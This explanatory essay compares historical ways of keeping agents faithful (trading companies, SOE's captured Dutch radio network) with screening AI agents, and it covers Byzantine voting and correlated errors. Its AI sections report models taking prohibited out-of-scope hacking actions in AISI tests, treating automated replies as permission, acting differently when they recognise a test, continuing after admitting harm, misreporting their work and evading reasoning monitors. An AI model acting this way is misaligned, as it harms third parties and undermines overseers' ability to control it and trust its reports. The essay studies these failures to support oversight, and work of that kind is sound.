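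### Careers, families and reputations

Future pay and the threat of dismissal worked on agents who expected a long career, but had little effect on those making their last voyage or able to find an equally good post elsewhere. A boycott closed off the other posts, but only if merchants heard the news, believed it and remembered the agent's name. An oath did little to restrain someone who had no conscience, fear of God or reputation to protect.

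Family ties also gave principals a reason to trust many agents. Yahya was liable for his late father's debts, and another Maghribi agent defended himself against a complaint by reminding his principal of his lineage. Erikson and Bearman note that merchants had traditionally worked with relatives or taken an agent's close kin as security, but the East India Company had grown too large to rely on these methods.

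Searches and accounts depended much less on the agent's life outside the job. A searcher who found beaver skins in a sailor's chest could take them back whether or not the sailor had a career, a family or a reputation to lose.

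## Choosing AI models that stay within their instructions

An AI agent has no salary, relatives or savings to lose, so most of what kept a trading company's agents honest does not work on it. But a principal can test it on a thousand practice tasks before giving it real work, which the Hudson's Bay Company could not do with its managers.

The principal tests a model together with its instructions and tools. Changing any of these can change the agent's behaviour, so a test of a model with one set of instructions is weaker evidence about how that model behaves with another set.

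Copies of one agent start out identical, so testing one gives evidence about all of them, but they also share any fault the tests missed. Starting 30,000 copies is in effect a single hiring decision, unlike hiring 30,000 clerks, a few of whom may be thieves.

### What a thousand clean tests prove

Suppose an agent completes 1,000 independent test runs without once going beyond its instructions. If it breaks its limits in a fraction p of runs, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)^1000. Statisticians usually take as the upper limit the value of p that makes this chance 5 per cent:

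(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 0.003, or 0.3 per cent.

The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but the tests cannot rule out 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. Among 30,000 agents, about the number Anthropic has reported on its main internal platform, that rate would mean about 90 violations if each agent made one such run.

| Test runs, all clean | Highest violation rate still possible, at 95% confidence | Expected violations among 30,000 agents at that rate |
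|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 885 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 90 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 9 |
| 90,000 | 0.003% | 1 |

To bring the last figure down to one, the principal has to run three times as many tests as there are agents. That may be practical for a short web search, but not for a task that takes an agent several days.

The runs also have to be independent. Suppose an agent always breaks its limits in 1 per cent of situations and never in the others. Testing it once in each of 500 situations would miss the fault less than 1 per cent of the time. Testing it five times in each of 100 situations also takes 500 runs, but would miss the fault 37 per cent of the time.

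A clean test record is also weaker evidence if the principal selected for it. Suppose a principal writes 20 versions of the instructions, tests each 1,000 times and keeps one that had no violations. Even if every version has a true violation rate of 0.3 per cent, there is a 64 per cent chance that at least one will show no violations in testing. Testing the chosen version again on new tasks would guard against this.

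None of these calculations covers real tasks that differ from the tests. If one real task in 20 involves a difficulty that the tests left out, and agents break their limits in a tenth of those tasks, 30,000 agents doing one task each would commit about 150 violations despite a perfect test record. OpenAI added a similar caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication, saying that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

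An agent may also recognise that it is being tested. If it recognises half the tests and behaves well in those regardless of how it would otherwise act, 1,000 clean runs count as only 500, and the upper limit doubles to 0.6 per cent. If it recognises all of them, the tests give no upper limit for real work.

### The UK tests of GPT-6 Astra

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests how well models can hack into simulated computer networks. Each task has rules about what the model may attack. In July 2026, AISI reported that every model it tested had at least sometimes tried to cheat by taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach its goal. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of tests, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The same month, AISI found that models in one exercise had acted against real people and organisations outside the exercise.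 AISI says the exercise covered seven models and 122 runs.

AISI then built a test for this kind of behaviour, described in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026). An automated system wrote 100 scenarios, and the researchers ran each one five times. The scenarios gave the model a difficult hacking challenge with a defined target, a summary of earlier attempts that had all failed, and what looked like accidental internet access. The researchers checked whether the model would attack outside software that the task gave it no permission to touch. Difficulty and persistence had also played a part in OpenAI's incident that July.

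Everything took place in a simulation, with another language model producing the results of the tested model's commands. AISI also switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, separate programs designed to block this kind of activity, to see what the model itself would do.

A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra carried out the full violation in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 faced fewer of the scenarios. Some runs ended when the model might still have gone further, so longer runs could have produced higher rates.

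AISI wanted scenarios likely to bring out the violation, so these results do not estimate how often the models would misbehave in ordinary work. Most office tasks do not involve hacking, and the released model would have the classifiers switched on.

The wording of the instructions made a large difference. The standard instructions listed the parts of the network that were in scope, which did not include the internet. Souly and colleagues added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, and tested it on the ten scenarios that had most often led to violations in early testing. Full violations fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. Even if those 49 runs were independent, the true rate with the added sentence could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per cent.

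In the same ten scenarios, without the added sentence, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission for a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, while the other two models never asked. Nobody was there to answer, so the test software replied to every question by telling the model to proceed using its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs, GPT-6 Astra treated this reply as permission, sometimes after noting that it was probably automatic. Anyone who leaves an agent running unattended could set the automatic reply to refuse permission.

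The simulation may have affected the results. GPT-6 Astra spotted some real mistakes in it and sometimes justified going ahead by saying that its targets were not real, so it might be more careful on a real network. It also claimed to find mistakes that did not exist, in one case because it miscounted a 64-character string as 63 characters. Souly and colleagues add that the action was outside the model's instructions whether or not the target was real.

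In OpenAI's own tests, the two newer models ranked the other way round. In a test based on the July incident, GPT-6 Astra never went beyond its authority, while GPT-5.6 Sol did in 48 per cent of cases, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra*. OpenAI also concluded that Astra was less likely overall to violate security and safety restrictions. OpenAI had switched off the usual safeguards in the July-based test too, so safeguards do not explain the difference. The scenarios differed, and both results may be right. A principal choosing between these models would need to know which test was more like the intended work.

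### Why a model scores zero

AISI later ran its scenarios on eight models, as Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The researchers also read the models' written reasoning to find out why the models stopped in the cases where they did.

| Model | Developer | Runs with the full violation | Main reason given for stopping in other runs |
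|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
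| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

GPT-5.5 has a perfect score, mostly because it expected to fail or did fail. A more capable model with the same attitude to its limits might have gone further. Opus 5.5 gave better reasons for stopping, but the newer Anthropic models suspected much more often that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues so cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test. Even without that doubt, a clean result in 100 scenarios is consistent with a fault in up to 3 per cent of similar ones.

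A model may acknowledge that an action is wrong and still take it, so asking it what it would do can't replace watching it work. Järviniemi and colleagues recreated the July incident in a simulation and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the person affected was real and had nothing to do with the test. When asked directly, Mythos 5 increasingly acknowledged that continuing would harm a real person and was out of scope, but when allowed to continue the task, it did so in every run they observed. After they added an explicit instruction to stop, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

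Six of the seven models in this experiment frequently continued when they had said, if asked, that continuing would cause harm. The result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the person was real, three models showed a clear gap between their answers and their conduct. A principal who screens agents by interview would be relying on what they say, much as the East India Company relied on oaths.

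### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day AISI published its results on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI said it had shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done, according to *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026). It also tended to go beyond its authorised task without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

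Both the deception and the overstepping are failures of faithful execution. Rai gives no failure rates, so an outsider cannot judge how far short the model fell. But OpenAI's decision to shelve the model shows that a newer version can be worse at keeping to its instructions even when it is better at other things. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reported that Jain said GPT-6.1 Astra had overcome earlier models' laziness. It also reported that OpenAI would keep the underlying model and train it further.

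OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, after pausing and then resuming the training of its most capable models. According to the company's safety report, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports and showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading programs that monitor its written reasoning.

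These comparisons are with GPT-6 Astra, so they don't show how much OpenAI improved on the version it shelved. The blogger argues that similar scores may even mean behaviour has got worse, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

A principal already using GPT-6 Astra has good commercial reasons to replace it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports prices per token that are 20 per cent lower, and a score 5.2 points higher on a benchmark of professional work at less than a third of the cost. But GPT-6 Astra had been out for only eleven weeks by then, and what the principal learned about its conduct in that time is uncertain evidence of how its replacement will behave.

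### Screening and warranties

Rauba and colleagues want to apply mechanism design to AI agents. In this branch of economics, a designer sets rules under which people with private information find it in their own interest to do what the designer wants. Each agent has a private type, θ, such as honest or dishonest. The designer chooses a decision rule, which limits or selects the outcome x, and a transfer rule, which sets the agent's payment or penalty, m. The agent's payoff is the value it places on the outcome plus the payment:

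v = u(x, θ) + m.

Good rules make different types behave differently, so that their choices reveal which type they are. A used-car warranty works this way. Suppose a sound car has a 5 per cent chance of needing a £1,000 repair and a bad car has a 50 per cent chance. A warranty then costs the seller an average of £50 on a sound car and £500 on a bad one. If buyers will pay £300 more for a car with a warranty, only sellers of sound cars will offer it. A buyer who insists on a warranty can therefore avoid the bad cars without inspecting any.

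Rauba and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear what a contract with an AI model would be, and suggest treating the model's public release as the moment of hiring. They leave open how to design contracts that would make models reveal what they can do, and whether reputation, credit-like scores or tournaments would improve models' behaviour.

Models are updated often, and an update can change an agent's type after the principal has screened it. If the penalty falls on a named agent, its operator can drop that name and start another copy. Both problems would be smaller if the developer gave the warranty, since it still has its assets when the model changes. A developer that had to pay for every violation would face ten times as many claims at a violation rate of 0.3 per cent as at 0.03 per cent, so it would have a reason to hold back a doubtful version. The principal would still have to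 detect violations before claiming for them.

### Contracts, adjustable trust and permissions

Tomašev and colleagues focus more on how to assign each task. They propose that every delegation specify who has authority, who is accountable for the outcome and what the agent's limits are. Tasks with objective criteria can have strict contracts that the agent either fulfils or does not. Tasks that depend on taste, such as designing a logo, need repeated human feedback instead.

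A strict contract works well even when agents appear under new names, because the principal can check the result whoever produced it. But an agent may break its limits and still produce a correct result, as could have happened in the AISI scenarios. To cover updates as well, a contract could name the exact model version, instructions and tools, and lapse when any of them changed.

Under their proposal, trust should match an agent's real abilities, and oversight should change with the task and circumstances. A delegating agent could do a task itself or give it to a subagent it knows fully, an agent it already trusts, or a stranger. These options differ in cost and in how much confidence they allow. A task that needs little background information could go to a less trusted agent, because that agent would see less private material.

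Tomašev and colleagues also want agents to question instructions that are formally acceptable but unclear in context, or to ask a human to confirm them. Otherwise a misunderstanding can pass down a chain of agents that each carry out what they received. GPT-6 Astra did ask in most of AISI's hardest scenarios, but asking did little good unless it reached a person or program that could refuse.

Adjustable trust lets a principal introduce updates cautiously. Suppose 300 of 30,000 agents switch to the new version first and do ten tasks each. If the new version breaks its limits in 0.3 per cent of tasks, the principal can expect about nine violations, compared with 900 if all 30,000 had switched at once. Because the trial uses real tasks, it also avoids some of the weaknesses of artificial tests. But the principal has to check the 300 agents' work much more closely than usual and should keep irreversible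 actions out of the trial.

### Whose reputation?

Both proposals include reputation, though Rauba and colleagues list it only as a research question. Among the Maghribi traders, a man's bad reputation stayed with him, and he lost business because of it. An AI agent's record is useful mainly as information, and only if it belongs to the right thing.

Suppose an operator offers one model under 20 names, and it breaks its limits in 2 per cent of tasks. After 50 tasks under each name, about seven of the names will probably still have spotless records. A principal who picks one of those seven gets the same model as under any other name. If the principal could combine the records, they would find about 20 violations in 1,000 tasks. To do that, they need a way to verify which model and instructions are behind each name.

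A record for the whole developer would survive a change of name, but it would be too broad, because one developer's models can differ widely. In AISI's eight-model test, rates ranged from 0 to 60 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 32 per cent for OpenAI's. Even between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, the rate fell from 60 per cent to 0.3 per cent. A record for an exact version with its instructions and tools is probably the most informative, but it is also the shortest, because it starts again with every update.

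A principal can discourage agents from starting again under new names by giving every newcomer few permissions until it has built up a record. For a human trader, starting again could mean years of lower income. But an AI agent's operator could build a new record within a day by running 1,000 easy tasks in parallel, so the principal might also require a deposit from the operator, much as the trading companies required bonds.

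Restrictions on access apply to any model, whatever it is called, unless the agent finds a way round them. In AISI's scenarios, the internet was outside the assigned scope but still seemed reachable, so staying within scope depended entirely on the model not trying to use it. OpenAI cut off its most capable models' internet access before it resumed training them, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

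## A captured resistance network: the Netherlands, 1942 to 1944

Even if a principal chooses an agent well, an enemy can take control of the agent and send reports in its name. This happened to the Special Operations Executive (SOE), a secret organisation that the British government set up in 1940 to carry out sabotage and arm resistance groups in occupied Europe. From March 1942, German counter-intelligence used a captured SOE radio operator in the Netherlands to send messages to London. SOE believed the messages and kept sending agents, most of whom the Germans captured as they landed by parachute. The affair is known as the Englandspiel, or "England game".

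### From one radio to eighteen

In November 1941, SOE dropped a radio operator, Huub Lauwers, and a saboteur, Thijs Taconis, into the Netherlands. The Germans arrested Lauwers on 6 March 1942. On 15 March he sent his first message under their control, and they were ready to jam the signal if he strayed from their text, according to *Operation North Pole*, Time's review of the memoirs of Hermann Giskes, the German officer in charge. SOE soon told Lauwers to receive another agent, who arrived on 27 March and was captured immediately, according to The Independent.

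SOE usually arranged by radio for a group of resistance members, called a reception committee, to meet an agent on landing, so whoever controlled the radio knew where and when to wait. Some of the new prisoners were operators with their own radios and codes, which gave the Germans more channels to London. By April 1943 they had 18. Reports from different channels could seem to confirm one another, although the Germans controlled all of them.

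In 1942, SOE began sending dozens of agents under its Plan for Holland, which was meant to build a secret army that would rise when the Allies invaded. Time quotes Giskes as saying that the British made their drops "rigidly and without variation for over a year".

The arrests also spread to people London had not sent. Anton van der Waals, a Dutch informer for the German security police, approached the agents and the resistance members working with them. A Dutch court held him responsible for the arrest of 83 resistance members. The research site englandspiel.eu includes in the same chain of arrests the National Committee, a resistance group around the socialist politician Koos Vorrink.

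*Het Englandspiel en de geheime diensten in Londen* (Becker and Becker, 2024) puts the number of captured SOE agents at 51. In 1953 a British member of parliament said 54 agents were captured and 47 executed at the Mauthausen concentration camp. According to Hansard's *British Secret Service (Mr. H. M. G. Lauwers)*, Foreign Secretary Anthony Eden called these figures "substantially correct" but did not accept that Lauwers was to blame.

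### The security check

In case an operator was captured, SOE gave each one a security check, a sign to put in every message to show that the sender was free. Lauwers's check was to garble every sixteenth letter. After his capture he left out the mistakes, so London should have known that the Germans had him.

Agents also had a bluff check, which they could reveal under interrogation. The Germans would then make sure every message contained the bluff check, but the true check would still be missing. This worked only if the agent kept the true check secret and somebody in London acted on its absence.

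In 1949 the British Foreign Office tried to explain why SOE had not concluded from missing security checks that its Dutch agents had been caught. It said that static had garbled many Dutch messages, so SOE often could not tell whether a check was missing. Many agents also forgot their instructions, and SOE's experience in other countries suggested that a missing check proved little. It added that people who run secret agents are reluctant to believe that the enemy has caught their agents. Lauwers contradicted part of this account when he told a Dutch parliamentary commission how strongly his SOE instructors had stressed the check.

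How much a missing check proves depends on why free operators leave it out. Suppose London starts with a 10 per cent suspicion that the Germans hold an operator, and that free operators omit the check in 20 per cent of messages and captured ones in 90 per cent. One missing check raises the suspicion to 33 per cent, and three in a row raise it to 91 per cent. But if the free operators' omissions all come from a fifth of them who never use the check, the second and third missing checks add almost nothing to the suspicion. SOE's staff could therefore explain away a long series of missing checks by deciding that the operator was forgetful.

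SOE might have settled the matter by asking a question that only the real agent could answer. Instead, it radioed one operator, "You ought to use your security checks", which revealed to the Germans that the checks existed. It made the same mistake in France. *SOE in France* (Bross, 1967), a review of the official history, describes a captured operator there who left out his check, received a reply asking him to include it in future, and did so from then on.

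The older British spy service, the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS, or MI6), may have done better. According to TracesOfWar's *England game*, SIS broke off contact when its captured operator Willem van der Reyden left out his security check. According to a note in a CIA file, Joseph Schreieder, a German police chief involved in the deception, recalled only that London did not answer. Schreieder also said that van der Reyden had revealed another agent's code and security check. If so, the Germans could have sent messages in that agent's name with the correct check.

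### What Leo Marks noticed

Early in 1943, SOE could not at first decipher about 20 per cent of its agents' messages, because frightened or hurried operators made coding mistakes. The Spectator (1998) recounts that Leo Marks, SOE's chief cryptographer, realised that none of these messages came from the Netherlands. He concluded that German experts were coding the Dutch messages in comfort.

If each Dutch message had a 20 per cent chance of being indecipherable, the chance that 50 in a row would all be readable was

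0.8^50 ≈ 0.000014,

or about 1 in 70,000. The real odds were less extreme, since some operators were more careful than others, but it would be odd for every operator in one country to be that careful. The Germans could force a prisoner to reveal a security check. It was less likely to occur to them that they should make mistakes.

In his own recollections, published half a century later, Marks said that he had tested his theory by sending an operator a message too garbled for an ordinary agent to read, and that the reply showed somebody had deciphered it. He also said that he reported his suspicions in January 1943 and that a superior told him not to discuss them. His account slightly weakens the Foreign Office's claim that static had hidden the checks, although static could spoil a few letters and leave a message readable.

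### How the deception ended

In early June 1943, the Air Ministry, whose aircraft carried SOE's agents, warned about the Dutch operations. On 23 June, SIS received a telegram reporting that the Germans had arrested eight SOE parachutists. SOE investigated but mainly doubted the source of the message.

In August, two captured agents, Pieter Dourlein and Ben Ubbink, escaped from a prison at Haaren and reached Switzerland, where they reported that the Germans controlled SOE's Dutch network. A further British inquiry found that something was badly wrong. Meanwhile, the Germans used a captured channel to tell London that the two men had changed sides. When they reached England in February 1944, the British locked them up in Brixton Prison. On 1 April the Germans ended the deception with a mocking telegram regretting that London was trying to do business in the Netherlands without them.

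### Error, pressure or sacrifice

The Dutch parliamentary commission questioned more than 200 Dutch witnesses and concluded in 1950 that London had made serious errors but that there had been no treason. The rumour that Seymour Bingham, head of SOE's Dutch section, was a traitor came from Schreieder, who had used it to break prisoners' spirits during interrogation.

The commission's evidence from Britain was weaker. SOE had lost much of its archive to clear-outs and a fire. The Foreign Office chose which officials the commission's chairman could meet, and those officials were free to withhold information. The Foreign Office also wanted a verdict of incompetence, because the alternatives would have damaged relations with the Netherlands.

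Pressure to show results may help explain the errors. SIS, the Foreign Office and the Air Ministry often refused to help SOE or opposed it, and SOE twice came close to being shut down. The economist Hugh Van der Mandele notes that until March 1943 it had only two other successes, its secret armies in France and the sabotage of a heavy-water plant in Norway. A growing Dutch network was therefore valuable to SOE in its quarrels in London, which gave SOE's staff a reason to believe in the network. But no document from the time shows anyone ignoring a warning for that reason.

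In a 2003 doctoral thesis, the lawyer Jo Wolters argued that SIS and the committee in charge of British double agents had found out about Lauwers's arrest and hidden it from SOE's Dutch section. He claimed that they then sacrificed the agents to mislead the Germans about Allied plans and keep German troops in the west. Becker and Becker reply that his conclusions rest on no established facts and that he ignores the evidence against them.

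The captured operator in France also counts against Wolters's argument. Van der Mandele, citing the historian M. R. D. Foot, notes that other SOE sections missed signs that the enemy controlled their radios. Carelessness and wishful thinking would explain those failures as well as the Dutch ones, while a secret plan for the Netherlands could explain only the Dutch ones.

### How far one capture spreads

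SOE also lost a large network in France. A circuit there usually had three agents from Britain: an organiser, a courier and a radio operator. The Prosper circuit, based in Paris, grew to about 30 agents and hundreds of French helpers, with contacts across northern France. The circuit collapsed after the Germans captured its leader, Francis Suttill, and others in June 1943. So many of its members knew one another that the police could follow contacts from person to person without deceiving London.

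Suppose each member of a network can lead the police to five other people, and the police catch each of them 30 per cent of the time. One capture then leads to 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 more on average, and those lead to 2.25 more. After ten rounds the expected total is 171 captures, and it keeps growing until the network runs out of people.

If each member can lead the police to only two others, the average falls to 0.6. The expected total, including the first capture, is then

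1 + 0.6 + 0.6² + 0.6³ + … = 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

| People each member can expose | Chance that the police catch each one | Further captures per capture | Expected total losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 30% | 1.5 | No limit |
| 3 | 30% | 0.9 | 10 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 12% | 0.6 | 2.5 |

The last row shows that a network can get the same protection by warning people quickly enough to reduce their chance of capture.

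These are averages, and the outcome of any one capture depends heavily on chance. If the number of further captures varies at random around its average (following a Poisson distribution), then even with an average of 1.5, the chain of captures ends on its own about 42 per cent of the time. A dangerously connected network may therefore survive several arrests and look safe. With an average of 0.6, more than half of first captures lead to no others, but about 3 per cent still lead to the loss of more than ten people.

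This calculation fits Prosper better than the Englandspiel, because it assumes that a prisoner can betray only people he already knows. Lauwers had few contacts to betray, but London kept sending him new ones. Most of the 51 captures took place over about 15 months, so the Germans captured three or four more agents for each month that the deception went undiscovered. SOE could have limited these losses by dropping some agents at places it never mentioned over the radio. If those agents had survived while the others disappeared, SOE would also have learned that something was wrong with the radio link.

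### What compartments cost

A compartment is a part of a group with its own permissions and contacts, so that a failure inside it does not spread. Britain's work in France had several, with separate sections running the purely British circuits, the Free French circuits, the escape routes and the links with a Polish underground. Resistance in France continued after the loss of Prosper. On 5 June 1944, the eve of the Normandy landings, saboteurs made 950 of 1,050 planned cuts in the French railways, according to Bross.

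Compartments also slow down messages, including warnings. Suppose a message takes a week to pass from one person to the next. If each recipient can pass it to five new people, it reaches 100 people in three weeks. If each can pass it to only two, it takes six weeks. If slower warnings raised the chance of capture from 30 to 45 per cent, the expected losses from one capture in a network with two contacts per member would rise from 2.5 to ten.

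Compartments in London also made the deception harder to detect. The British did not let the Dutch intelligence services see the original telegrams, so the people who knew the country best could not look for oddities in them. Marks had the evidence from the codes, the Air Ministry knew about the flights, and SIS had its own sources in the Netherlands. The Foreign Office admitted in 1949 that several technical clues, each of little weight, should together have revealed the truth.

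SOE became more cautious after the collapse. *Holland*, a chapter of its official in-house history, records that flights resumed in March 1944 on condition that agents dropped "blind", with nobody waiting for them. *Holland* calls the results "tenuous". By the end of August, SOE had set up four fairly permanent radio centres, three of them working, and had delivered only 73 Sten guns and 35 rifles. The Germans shot down three of the nine aircraft, and France had a higher priority, but the blind drops also limited the results. An agent without a reception committee had to find the resistance alone, and one pair lost their radio when they landed.

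After a wave of arrests in the autumn, SOE told its agents to avoid the resistance unless contact was essential, and to focus on surviving until spring. It urged the Dutch command to give its regions more independence and to keep saboteurs apart from the reserves. The Germans kept catching operators and local leaders, but in early 1945 SOE still had radio contact with every area. Its deliveries to the resistance fell from 996 containers in October to 53 in January, partly because of bad weather and fear of reprisals.

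## Redundant computers and volunteer computing: outvoting faulty members

The Germans could make false reports from SOE's captured radios confirm one another. Engineers face a similar danger when they build a reliable computer out of several unreliable ones. They rely on replication, which means giving the same task to several members and comparing their answers. Replication suits a principal who cannot watch its agents, because the principal doesn't need to know how they work. But it fails if too many members are faulty or if they all make the same mistake.

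### Why three generals cannot agree

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some may be traitors, who can send any message they like. A commander orders each lieutenant to attack or retreat, and the lieutenants then tell each other what they heard. The loyal lieutenants must all obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. In a computer, the generals are processors, the traitors are faulty ones, and the commander might be a sensor that sends the others a reading.

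Suppose a commander has two lieutenants, Anna and Boris. The commander is loyal and orders both to attack, but Boris is a traitor and tells Anna that he was ordered to retreat. Anna must attack, because the commander is loyal. Now suppose the commander is the traitor, and orders Anna to attack and Boris to retreat. Boris truthfully tells Anna that he was ordered to retreat. Anna has received the same messages as before, so she must attack again. By the same reasoning, Boris must obey his own order and retreat. The two loyal lieutenants then do different things, so no rule works for three generals if one may be a traitor.

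Adding a third lieutenant, Clara, solves the problem. Each lieutenant tells the other two what the commander ordered, then follows the majority of the three orders: the one received directly and the two reported by the others. If a loyal commander orders an attack and Boris lies about it, Anna and Clara each still count two orders to attack. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and report truthfully, so they have the same three orders and reach the same decision.

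It takes at least 3f + 1 generals to tolerate f traitors. Suppose some method let six generals tolerate two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the part of two, and one traitor among the three would count as two among the six. The method would therefore let three generals tolerate one traitor, which is impossible.

Lamport and colleagues give a method that tolerates f traitors among 3f + 1 generals, but it needs many messages because lieutenants must also report what others told them. Four generals need 9 messages to tolerate one traitor, seven need 156 to tolerate two, and ten need 3,609 to tolerate three.

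All this assumes that a traitor can misreport what others said. If every message carries an unforgeable signature, Boris can't claim that a loyal commander told him to retreat, because he has no signed order to show. If the commander signs two different orders, the lieutenants exchange them, see that he is a traitor, and fall back on an agreed default such as retreating. Three generals can then tolerate one traitor, and the loyal members of a larger group can agree however many traitors there are. But a signature only proves who sent a message. If SOE's operators had used signatures, the Germans could have forced Lauwers to sign.

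A principal can often prevent AI agents from sending conflicting messages to different members by having software it trusts give every agent the same task and count the answers. The honest agents then only need to outnumber the faulty ones, so 2f + 1 agents are enough to tolerate f faulty ones, or three agents to tolerate one. The stricter requirement applies when agents must agree on something among themselves, or when the orchestrator may be faulty.

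Agreement on an input also doesn't make the input correct. Processors can agree on a reading from a broken radar, and agents can agree on a false statement they all read on the same web page.

### How much a vote can remove

Suppose three workers each get 5 per cent of their answers wrong, and their errors are independent. The chance that at least two of them are wrong about the same question is

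3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007,

or about 0.7 per cent. A majority vote is wrong at most this often, because the workers who are wrong must also give the same wrong answer to win.

Now suppose each worker is still wrong 5 per cent of the time, but in 2 per cent of cases a shared fault makes them all give the same wrong answer.

| Workers | Wrong majority, independent errors | Wrong majority, with a fault that all share in 2% of cases |
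|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 2.0% |
| 9 | 0.003% | 2.0% |

With the shared fault, no number of workers can bring the error rate below 2 per cent. Five workers come close to that limit, so adding four more takes 80 per cent more work and barely lowers the error rate.

Often the errors overlap only partly. A common formula converts N voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

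N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two voters' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives the example of eight attempts by one model with a correlation of 0.3, which count as 2.6 independent attempts. With a correlation of only 0.1, a thousand voters count as about ten, according to *Odds Law* (2026).

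The formula measures how much the share of votes varies, not how often the majority is wrong. *Odds Law* also proves that a very large group will almost always be right if each voter remains more likely to be right than wrong, whatever the shared influences. The limit comes from questions that most voters are likely to get wrong, because adding voters then makes a wrong majority more certain.

### Twenty-seven programs for the same job

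Engineers once hoped to avoid shared software faults by having separate people write versions of the same program, a method called N-version programming. Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether such programs fail independently. They asked 27 students at two American universities to each write a program that decided from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests, and then all 27 were run on the same million tests.

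The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1 per cent of the tests. But on 1,255 tests, at least two programs failed together. Independent failures at the same rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed together.

Some of the students made the same mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not with a computer's limited precision. The program also had to tell whether three points lay on a straight line, in which case the angle at one of them is either zero or 180 degrees. More than one student forgot one of these cases. Shared faults appeared at both universities, and the student with the most experience of this kind of programming had several.

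Knight and Leveson thought the programs might share errors because some parts of the problem were harder for everyone, or because testing removed the unusual mistakes and left the common ones. They did not blame the specification, which they had improved after an earlier experiment. They said their result might not extend to other programs, and that voting could still help, though less than the theory of independent errors predicted.

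Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, where they accused some of these critics of making inaccurate statements about it. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that a system's programs fail independently when the system has to be extremely reliable.

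Some engineers used a second program only to detect errors. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the wing flaps and slats, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed too much. Swedish State Railways also used two programs, and turned the signals red if their outputs differed. Two programs are enough for this because the system can stop without identifying which one is right. A principal could similarly block an irreversible action whenever two agents disagree about it, although this would not catch a fault that both agents share.

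Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026). They used 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 initial tests. At least two of these programs failed on 429 of the next million tests, whereas independent failures would have produced about 115 such tests. The researchers traced most of the errors to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

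Voting still helped a lot on average. A single program failed 387 times in a million tests, whereas a majority vote among three failed 131 times. If the programs had failed independently, the vote would have failed less than once. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 never failed. The rest failed about 416 times each, no better than a typical single program. A principal who picks three programs therefore has about a two-in-three chance of getting a trio with no observed failures, but cannot tell from the programs' agreement whether they are such a trio.

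### Shared mistakes among language models

Models from different companies may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models choose the same wrong answer in multiple-choice tests. (This is a different group from the Kim and colleagues who compared team designs.) Among 71 models, when two were both wrong on a question, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In a larger collection of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

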